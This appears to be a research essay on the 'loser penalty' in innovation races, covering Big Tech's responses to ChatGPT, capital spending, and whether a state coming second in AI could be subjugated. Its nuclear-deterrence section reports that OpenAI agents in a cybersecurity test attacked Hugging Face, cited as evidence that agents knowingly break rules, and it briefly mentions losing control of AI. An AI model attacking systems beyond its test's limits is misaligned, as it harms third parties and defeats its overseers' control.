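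| How soon the company expects a rival to succeed, on average | Value of the old product until then | Gain from inventing the new product today |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 40 |
| In ten years | 30 | 70 |
| In two years | 10 | 90 |
| In six months | 3 | 97 |

A newcomer with no product would gain 100 in every row. The established company always has less to gain, but the difference almost disappears when it thinks a rival is about to succeed. A company can therefore neglect a technology for years and then suddenly spend heavily on it, even though its market is worth no more than before.

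Gilbert notes that pre-emption can occur even under uncertainty if the old product remains a good substitute for the new one. In some numerical examples, the monopolist then invests more than twice as fast as the newcomer. So theory alone doesn't settle whether a threatened company will outspend its challenger.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) offers some evidence from the hard disk industry. Igami uses data on manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to separate firms' wish to protect old products from their wish to enter before rivals. In the version published in 2017, he estimated that established firms' fear of damaging their own sales explained at least 57 percent of the innovation gap between them and newcomers, even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals.

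### Close rivals and distant ones

These models have one established company and one challenger. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied whole industries using British companies' patents from 1973 to 1994. Patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further. Their explanation is that companies with similar technology innovate to escape competition, while companies that are behind see little profit in catching up with a rival they would then have to compete with.

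In a 2009 paper on foreign firms entering Britain, Aghion and another group of colleagues found a similar split. The threat of entry encouraged innovation in industries close to the world's best technology and discouraged it in industries further behind.

A penalty makes a company work harder only if the work could prevent it, so the same threat can have opposite effects on different companies. Suppose a company earns 50 and would earn 60 after improving its product, so improvement is worth 10. Now suppose there is an even chance that a foreign firm will arrive and take the whole market from any company without the best technology. For a company one step from the best, improvement guarantees 60 instead of an average of 25, so it is worth 35. For a company two steps behind, improvement raises the average only from 25 to 30, so it is worth 5.

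In the research races described earlier, the follower often gives up, and *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in some models even a tiny lead is enough to cause this. But Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower often spends more than the leader, because a leader that has already built up a lot of knowledge can reduce its effort.

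### Google's "code red"

Google had most of the technology behind ChatGPT before OpenAI released the chatbot. Google's researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network that ChatGPT uses, in 2017. The company had also built a chatbot called LaMDA but had let few people try it. Limiting access looks like the replacement effect, since a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. Google's managers worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage the company's reputation, which is a separate reason to wait.

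On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, redirected several teams to work on AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and merged its two main AI laboratories that April.

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Financial Times that any profit from search would be extra for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its own, which is the contrast Arrow drew between a newcomer and a monopolist.

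In July 2024 Pichai defended Google's spending on catching up, telling investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". But part of his reasoning was that Google could use any spare data centres for something else, which would reduce its losses if it over-invested. That reason does not depend on fear of a rival.

The feared loss has not happened so far. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts revenue from Google Search and related products at $63.35 billion for July to September 2026, up 12 percent from a year earlier. Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years and that Google's Gemini app had reached a billion users.

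Some of Google's advertising figures were weaker. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that clicks on Google's advertisements grew by 8 percent in the quarter, compared with 11 percent over the first nine months of the year. Google also showed 14 percent fewer advertisements on partner sites. This might mean people visit other websites less when Google answers their questions itself, though it could have other causes.

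### Meta starts again, and OpenAI takes fright

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released its Llama 4 AI models in April 2025 to a disappointing reception. That June it paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered some researchers pay packages worth over $100 million, according to press reports. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division.

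Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but the risk of moving too slowly was greater. A year earlier, he had warned that a company that fell behind would be badly placed in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. He was talking about being shut out of future markets at least as much as losing Meta's existing one.

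OpenAI, which had alarmed Google, became alarmed itself after Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews in November 2025. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a staff memo reported by the Wall Street Journal and The Information. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

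Altman wrote this memo for employees, so it is better evidence of fear than a speech to shareholders would be. It also shows that OpenAI, the leader at least in chatbot users, sped up as a rival drew close. In Aghion's terms, the two companies had become close enough for competition to spur both.

### What Alphabet and Meta are spending

If fear alone explained the spending, it should have jumped soon after ChatGPT appeared. The table shows the capital spending reported by Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in billions of dollars. Most of this spending is on data centres and the equipment in them.

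| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |

Alphabet's spending hardly changed in the year after its "code red", and Meta's fell. The first response to the alarm was to reassign staff. The large spending increases came from 2024 onwards, when paying customers were asking for AI services and the companies had seen what larger models could do. The delay does not rule out fear as a motive, because data centres take time to build, advanced chips were scarce in 2023, and both companies were cutting other costs that year.

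The latest results from Alphabet and Meta, in the next table, show how large their spending has become. Alphabet's cash flow and capital spending figures come from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), and its other figures come from Xinhua. Meta's figures come from its quarterly report to investors, Meta (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

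| July to September 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6bn, up 25% | $64.6bn, up 26% |
| Operating income | $40.6bn, up 30% | $13.0bn, down 37% |
| Capital spending | $51.4bn | $34.9bn |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1bn | −$2.1bn |

*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) notes that Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in a year. Operating income fell because of a different expense, the $9.89 billion Meta set aside for a legal agreement with U.S. states over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, operating income would have risen by 11 percent.

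Alphabet has begun to rely on outside money. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), it had negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row, borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that its finance chief still expects capital spending to "increase significantly in 2027". Rijo adds that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running beyond 2031. Commitments on that scale make it expensive for Alphabet to slow down, even if it stops fearing that it will lose its market to generative AI.

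Microsoft spends at a similar rate. In the last three months of 2025, its capital spending was $37.5 billion, or 46 percent of its $81.3 billion in revenue. Its cloud customers had signed contracts worth $625 billion in future revenue, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI.

### Companies that shrank, sold out or bought in

Chegg sold homework help to students, who could get similar help from ChatGPT for free. It initially tried to compete, and in April 2023 it announced a tutor called CheggMate, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Two weeks later its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that ChatGPT was hurting the company's growth, and Chegg's shares lost nearly half their value in a day.

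Few companies had more to fear from generative AI than Chegg. In the third quarter of 2025, its revenue was $77.7 million, 43 percent less than a year earlier. That October it announced it would cut 45 percent of its staff, and it moved its focus to courses in workplace skills. But Chegg was far smaller than Meta, which spent 45 times Chegg's 2022 revenue of $767 million on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

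Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, cut 28 percent of its staff in October 2023. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on the site fell by a quarter relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use. By December 2025, Stack Overflow users were posting fewer than 5,000 questions a month, down from about 200,000 at the peak in 2014. The decline started well before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it.

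In 2024 the company agreed to supply Google and OpenAI with its archive of questions and answers, and it also sells software that businesses use to share knowledge internally. It now earns money from the technology that drew users away from its website, so defeat is less costly and it has little reason to build a rival model.

Some companies that built their own models also dropped out of the competition. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to develop a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, and the company switched to selling AI services to businesses.

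Apple's case suggests that rich companies can withdraw too. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind its assistant Siri, would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Apple could easily have afforded to invest more. In its financial year to September 2025, it had revenue of $416 billion and capital spending of about $13 billion. Alphabet had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, and its capital spending was seven times Apple's.

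Apple had less to lose. People still needed a phone to use a chatbot, and Apple's revenue reached a record $143.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. It could also pay to use the AI it had failed to build. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) points out that pre-emption depends on an unstated assumption that the winner cannot sell its patent. If it can, the company that invents most cheaply wins the race and the established company buys the patent. A loser that can buy the winner's technology has a much smaller *L*.

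Partial ownership can have a similar effect. ABC Color cites a report that Alphabet's investment losses came from its holdings in SpaceX and in Anthropic, one of Google's main AI rivals. If Google lost customers to Anthropic, Alphabet would recover some of the loss as its Anthropic shares rose in value.

### Money without new habits

Even when fear leads a company to invest more, the money may not help. Clark Gilbert, a management scholar (not the economist quoted above), published a 2005 study of how eight American newspapers responded to the internet. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises his distinction between resource rigidity, a failure to change what a company invests in, and routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those investments.

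He found that managers who saw the internet as a threat put money into websites they had previously neglected. But they also took decisions back from junior staff, cut down on experiments and concentrated on protecting the newspaper. As a result, many of the sites were copies of the printed edition. Newspapers did better when they ran the website as a separate business and brought in outsiders who saw the internet as an opportunity.

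ESCP notes that the study has limitations, which later researchers have tried to address by repeating and extending it. Eight newspapers are a small sample, and all of them faced the same technology. But the finding matters for contest models, which usually assume that a dollar buys the same progress regardless of the spender's state of mind. If fear doubles a laggard's budget but halves the progress each dollar buys, the laggard makes no more progress than it would have without the fear.

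Google's first response has some of these features. It rushed out Bard with a promotional video in which the chatbot made a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Meta created a new laboratory under an outsider, which is closer to what worked for the newspapers. Meta has since released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg calls its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the best available. He is not an independent judge of his own product, and Meta also spent far more money the second time, so it is hard to say how much the reorganisation contributed.

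### Fear or customers

The spending figures do not by themselves show that fear is driving these companies, because a company with no rivals would also build data centres if customers would pay to use them. Google's cloud business, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, took in $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Its operating income rose by $7.5 billion, while Alphabet's total operating income rose by about $9.4 billion. Most of Alphabet's improvement therefore came from the cloud business, not the one ChatGPT threatened.

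Signed contracts also explain Microsoft's spending better than a loser penalty does. Microsoft had little search revenue to protect in 2022 and entered the contest as the challenger, yet it now spends about as large a share of its revenue as Alphabet does. But Microsoft may also fear for its office software if AI systems start doing the work people now use that software for.

Meta's spending is better evidence of fear, since the company makes nearly all its money from advertising and has not had a large cloud business to justify its data centres, yet it spends a larger share of its revenue on them than Alphabet does. But some of this spending would make sense even without a rival to fear, because AI also helps Meta choose which advertisements to show. In the third quarter of 2026, it displayed 10 percent more advertisements at prices 14 percent higher.

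Executives' statements cannot settle the matter either, because Pichai and Zuckerberg were defending expensive plans to investors who might sell their shares, and warning about the danger of falling behind helps justify such plans. Investors are not always persuaded. Alphabet's shares fell by about 9 percent after its latest results, partly because of the negative cash flow. If the company were spending mainly to please shareholders, it would presumably have cut back by now.

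The best comparison is probably between Meta and Apple. Both were rich, both had fallen behind in AI by 2025, and neither had a cloud business like Google's. Meta spent heavily to catch up, while Apple licensed a rival's model. The difference fits the idea that a company keeps competing when losing would hurt it and it cannot pay to avoid the harm. Zuckerberg had complained for years that Meta depended on Apple, which controls the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI as well. But this is only one pair of companies, and Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can take risks that Apple's managers could not.

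As with the bomb programmes, studying only the contestants that kept going, in this case Alphabet and Meta, would lead us to overstate how much fear keeps contestants competing. Chegg was in more danger than either company and tried to compete with its own AI product, but it couldn't pay for a model that would have set it apart from the free chatbots its customers already used.

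## How much a state would lose by coming second in AI

When Apple fell behind in AI, it could rent Google's model for a reported $1 billion a year. A state that falls behind might also be able to rent the leader's AI, or it might lose its independence, and the size of the loser penalty depends on which is more likely. Nobody can measure the penalty yet, because no country has AI powerful enough to dominate the others. But we can work out what would have to be true for a state to lose its independence by coming second.

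The calculations in this section are the author's own unless attributed to a named work.

### From lower income to subjugation

A loss is existential for a state if the state can no longer govern itself and has little prospect of recovering.

| Loss | What it could look like | Existential for a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | Its companies lose export markets to a rival's AI | No |
| Dependence | Its banks, hospitals and army rely on AI that a foreign supplier can switch off | Only if it cannot defend itself without that AI |
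| Coercion | A rival threatens to shut down its power grid unless it makes concessions | Only if the demands have no limit |
| Subjugation | A rival decides who governs it | Yes |

According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A gap can widen this much while both countries get richer. If Britain's income had risen tenfold, for example, Mali's would have doubled. But France, another industrial country, conquered what is now Mali in the late nineteenth century. A large enough income gap can make a state easier to conquer, even though lower income does not itself end the state's independence.

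*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear weapons still deterred a nuclear attack. The state might, for instance, have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome nuclear weapons too and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. In the table, the first corresponds to coercion and the second to subjugation.

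Coercion can turn into subjugation, as it did for the Baltic states after they accepted Soviet bases in 1939. They recovered their independence in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that AI surveillance could support a totalitarian regime that never collapses, which would make losing worse than it was for most conquered countries.

A government can also fall while its state survives. If a rival used its lead to bring down the Chinese Communist Party, China would still exist, but the people deciding how hard to race would lose power and perhaps their lives.

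The case for expecting subjugation rests on four claims: that a lead in AI grows instead of fading, that the leader turns it into military or economic dominance before its rivals catch up, that its technology defeats their nuclear weapons, and that it then chooses to dominate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

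### Whether a lead in AI grows

AI systems already help build their successors. If they could do all the research themselves, the leader's systems might improve faster than its rivals' weaker ones, widening its lead. Researchers call a rapid version of this an intelligence explosion. It might start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, and lead to superintelligence, which would be far better than any human.

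In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap tends to shrink or grow on its own, but the gaps also widen one another. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, better AI gets used more widely, and the extra income pays for more chips.

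A lead can therefore grow even without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful, it grows if the product of the strengths of the two links between quality and use is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise shrink. In one of Sytsma's examples, both links have a strength of 0.9 and both gaps would otherwise shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year. The lead grows because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. With links of 0.05 and 0.1 and rates of 0.25, the lead fades.

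Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how fast investment responded. In the remaining runs the gap tended to widen, but on average the leader was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

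Sytsma acknowledges that these shares are not forecasts. They depend heavily on the assumption that the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself is equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to 0.5. As a result, a technology lead reinforces itself in five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produce 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The model is much more useful for studying what follows from an intelligence explosion than for judging whether one will happen.

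The upper limit of 0.5 is itself a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that better software doubles the effective computing power behind AI about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. They think automating AI research might speed this up three to six times. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up, assumes that half of the extra progress improves the AI's quality and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of that, and gets

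0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53.

If rivals failed to copy only a tenth, the result would be 0.21.

Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is harder to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to the crucial role of coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, in building new AI. It cites PostTrainBench, a March 2026 test that gave agents ten hours and one advanced chip to turn a basic language model into a useful assistant. The best agent's models scored 23 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions produced by AI companies. Newer agents are more capable, but even a perfect score would not show how fast research moves when somebody must also choose the questions and pay for large experiments.

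Progress may also get harder for the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns. Meanwhile, followers can train their systems on the answers the leader's model gives to customers. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that AI might keep finding more efficient ways to train AI, in which case large leads could still appear.

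### Whether rivals can catch up in time

A lead in AI is useful only if it is wide enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals just behind it.

How far ahead a lead of a few months puts a state depends on how fast AI is progressing. If better software doubles effective computing power every six months, a rival six months behind gets half as much as the leader from the same chips. If progress were four times faster, there would be four doublings in six months, and the leader would have 16 times as much. A rival only a few months behind could then be able to do far less than the leader.

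Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In October 2025 it had put the average lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about 3 months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between the two estimates shows how much they depend on method. Both estimates compare released models' test results, and companies may keep better models for their own use.

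Copying a model does not close a gap in hardware either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both the number of AI chips it has and the quality of its models. If two countries have the same model but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many AI workers.

Laggards can also steal from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3, while stopping a well-resourced state's top-priority operations takes level 5. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that theft will get harder once AI systems do the research, since no humans will know the secrets and no spy can join the team. That is plausible for spying but less so for hacking, because it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

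The post itself, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether a leader could dominate through economic growth alone. Today, two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots replaced human workers, a country could turn its output into more labour, so its growth rate would rise with the size of its economy. Forethought, a research organisation, represents this as

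*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40 percent, and they begin by growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years the larger has 69 percent of the total, and after 15 years it has 86 percent.

Trade weakens this argument. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow like a single economy, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share above half, noting that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. It also says the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

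Forethought finds the spread of technology a more serious objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers. They might tell workers in Germany how to build robots, for example, but those robots would then be in Germany, not the United States. A country could outgrow the rest of the world only if its government stopped its companies from making such sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

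History gives some reason to expect diffusion. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from spreading technologies such as electricity through the whole economy than from inventing them first. Spreading them took decades and many ordinary engineers. He and Allan Dafoe have also argued from the history of electricity that armies are slow to benefit from such technologies. AI could break the pattern because, unlike earlier technologies, it might train workers and redesign factories for its own use. But robot factories would still take time to build, and armies would still need weapons as well as designs for them.

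A follower that waits for proof that the lead is growing may act too late to stop it. Sytsma tests a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, investment and infrastructure, imposed once the leader has five times the follower's income. The package prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one.

### Whether AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent

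A nuclear-armed state that would lose a war can still threaten its enemy with more damage than victory is worth. To do this, it needs a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment point out that states have found it difficult to impose their will fully on nuclear-armed rivals. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, they think AI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more than its effect on economies or conventional forces.

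Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might undermine a second strike. It could make the ocean "transparent", so submarines could no longer hide, or it could find every mobile missile launcher on land. Better missile defences could stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

An attacker would need to be extremely reliable. If a state has 200 missiles and an attack destroys each one with 99 percent probability, the chance that at least one survives is still 87 percent. If the attacker can also shoot down nine in ten of the survivors, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 18 percent, which is still a terrible risk if the missile is aimed at a city.

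These figures assume that each missile survives or fails independently. A cyberattack that disabled the command system could stop all 200 at once, which is the strongest reason to think AI might succeed where ordinary weapons would not. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" of this sort.

AI can break into computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation as evidence that AI agents knowingly break rules. The attack is weak evidence about nuclear command systems, which governments isolate and guard far more carefully than a company guards its website. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum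 add that states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even during wars.

According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear states could defeat such methods with countermeasures, such as decoys or more launchers, that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post, replies that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily, because a state without comparable AI will not be able to improve its defences as quickly as the leader improves its methods of attack. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) likewise attributes the danger to a gap between the two sides.

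Fearon's position seems stronger for the early years of a lead, because the leader cannot safely test a disarming attack and would have to be nearly certain of success before risking its own cities. The reply becomes more convincing if the lead lasts long enough for the leader to build new kinds of weapons in large numbers.

Fear of such an attack could do damage even if the attack would fail. Brundage warns, in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that a state might strike first if it thought a rival's AI was about to neutralise its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states might let machines decide when to launch, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automated launch would make a disarming attack harder but accidental war more likely.

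### Whether the winner would dominate

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world. Past conquerors had to pay for armies and occupation, and their own people might turn against the war. If machines did the fighting and policing, a winner that wanted to dominate would have fewer reasons to hold back.

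A winner might also act out of fear. A rival that could catch up might one day build something dangerous, so the winner would be tempted to stop it while still ahead. The winner might regard this as self-defence, but the rival would still lose its independence.

While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. This is some evidence that a leading state can show restraint, but a war would still have done the United States great harm, so it never had the kind of advantage this argument depends on.

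Another reason to expect restraint from a democracy, according to Forethought, is that many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade and making everyone poorer for the sake of dominance. But Forethought adds that a small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI could ignore such objections. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. A state that comes second therefore has to judge the winner's future governments as well as its present one.

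A rich winner could afford to be generous. If its income were 100 times a rival's, giving away 1 percent would double the rival's income. The rival would then be materially better off than before, but would depend on the gift continuing.

The winning state might not be in control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an intelligence explosion that gave one state a huge lead would also make the AI harder for people to control. A disaster caused by losing control would be terrible for everyone, including the winner, so it adds nothing to the difference between coming first and second.

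### What could make second place safe

A loser penalty is less frightening if a state can escape it without winning. China's first atomic bomb gave it some protection even though four other countries had built one first. It's not clear what would give a state similar protection in AI, and the answer depends on what kind of loss the state faces.

To avoid being cut off from AI, a state needs a good enough model under its own control and the chips and electricity to run it. Open-weight models currently provide such a model at little cost. To resist coercion, it needs AI that can find and repair weaknesses in its networks about as fast as the leader can exploit them, so it needs better AI as the leader improves. To avoid subjugation, a nuclear-armed state needs to keep its second-strike capability, which may also mean keeping up with the leader's ability to find submarines and missiles.

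Hendrycks and colleagues think states can stop a rival from seeking a strategic monopoly by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. If they are right, the threshold for a laggard is the ability to disrupt the leader's AI projects, which depends little on the quality of its own AI.

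*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and because intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival in this way over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

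Sabotage might work only at first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which could leave attackers unable to find the projects they want to threaten. They see deterrence as a possible but dangerous way to gain time for cooperation and safety research.

### China, the United States and middle powers

China is more exposed to the worst case than the United States because its nuclear arsenal is smaller. In the earlier example, a state with 200 missiles had an 18 percent chance of getting at least one through, and having 1,500 separate weapons would raise that to 78 percent. The real difference is smaller because the United States puts many warheads on each submarine. China also has less access to advanced chips, although the United States has relaxed some of its restrictions. However, China has an enormous manufacturing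 base, and Forethought thinks a Chinese lead could become dominant if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-up.

If the United States came second, it would probably lose income and influence long before its independence was at risk. Allies that rely on it for protection and technology might turn to China. That would be a serious loss for a country used to leading, but the United States would still have a large nuclear arsenal and a rich economy. It would face subjugation only if China's lead grew very large and let China overcome American nuclear weapons.

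Middle powers, such as Germany, Japan and Brazil, are unlikely to come first whatever they do. They will probably depend on foreign AI, so who wins matters more to them than where they place. Even a leading state that had not found a way to overcome nuclear deterrence could subjugate a country without nuclear weapons, unless an ally protected it. Such a country may therefore have more to lose than China or the United States but less reason to race, because its own spending would hardly change the result.

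Some middle powers can make themselves hard to replace. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies others. A leader that cut them off would slow its own progress, at least until it learned to do without them. Taiwan's importance also puts it in danger, since Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a war over the island more likely.

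Joining the leader's bloc may not protect a middle power permanently. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that shared values or binding commitments might hold a bloc together, but a small member would have to rely on them after losing the means to object.

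### When the penalty is large

Doubts about dominance should affect how both winning and losing look. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to race. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| What the country does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
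| Races, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections | 3 | 1 |

They lower the payoff when both countries race, because racing makes catastrophe more likely, and they lower the payoff from racing alone, because it may not bring dominance. They leave the payoff for holding back against a racing rival at 0. But if the rival is less likely to achieve dominance, losing to it is also less bad, as they say in a note. If the payoff for holding back rose above 1, holding back would be better even against a rival certain to race. Whether a country should race when its rival does therefore depends on the size of the loser penalty.

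The penalty can be large even when subjugation is unlikely. Suppose a subjugated state would lose 1,000, or 25 times the prize of 40 that the laggard could win in the earlier examples. The table shows the expected loss when a government gives each of the four claims the same probability, given that the claims before it are true. For a state with no nuclear weapons and no protector, only three of the claims need to be true, because there is no deterrent to defeat.

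| Probability of each claim | Chance of subjugation, nuclear-armed state | Expected loss | Chance of subjugation, state without nuclear weapons | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 656 | 73% | 729 |
| 50% | 6% | 63 | 13% | 125 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.8% | 8 |

If each claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, the nuclear-armed state has a 6 percent chance of subjugation and an expected loss of 63. That is slightly more than the penalty of 60 that was enough to make the laggard compete as hard as the leader in the contest where winning was worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the laggard. If each claim has a 20 percent chance, subjugation adds almost nothing to the expected loss, most of which comes from dependence and lower income.

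Coming second would be an existential loss for a nuclear-armed state only if AI progress becomes so fast that a few months' lead is decisive, the leader can keep its models and chips from others, an attack could disable the whole deterrent at once, and nobody inside the leading country can restrain its government. A state without nuclear weapons could lose its independence even if the leader were much less far ahead. If models continue to spread within months and states that are behind can buy enough chips to run them, most states that came second would lose income and some freedom of action, and they could spend later to recover both.

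## What governments believe they would lose, and whether reassurance can change it

A government decides how hard to race based on what it thinks would happen if it lost. A state that comes second in AI may lose only some income and freedom of action, but a government that expects to lose its independence will race as if its independence were at stake. A government that underestimates the danger may give up too early.

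The calculations in this section are the author's own unless attributed to a named work.

### When a government misjudges the penalty

The table again uses the contest in which winning is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the laggard. The leader faces no penalty for losing and knows what the laggard believes.

| Real penalty on the laggard | Penalty it expects | All-pay: laggard's effort | All-pay: real payoffs (leader, laggard) | Lottery: laggard's effort | Lottery: real payoffs (leader, laggard) |
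|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 60, 0 | 8.2 | 51, 3 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 0, −30 | 25 | 25, −5 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 0, −60 | 25 | 25, −35 |
| 60 | 0 | 8 | 60, −48 | 8.2 | 51, −40 |

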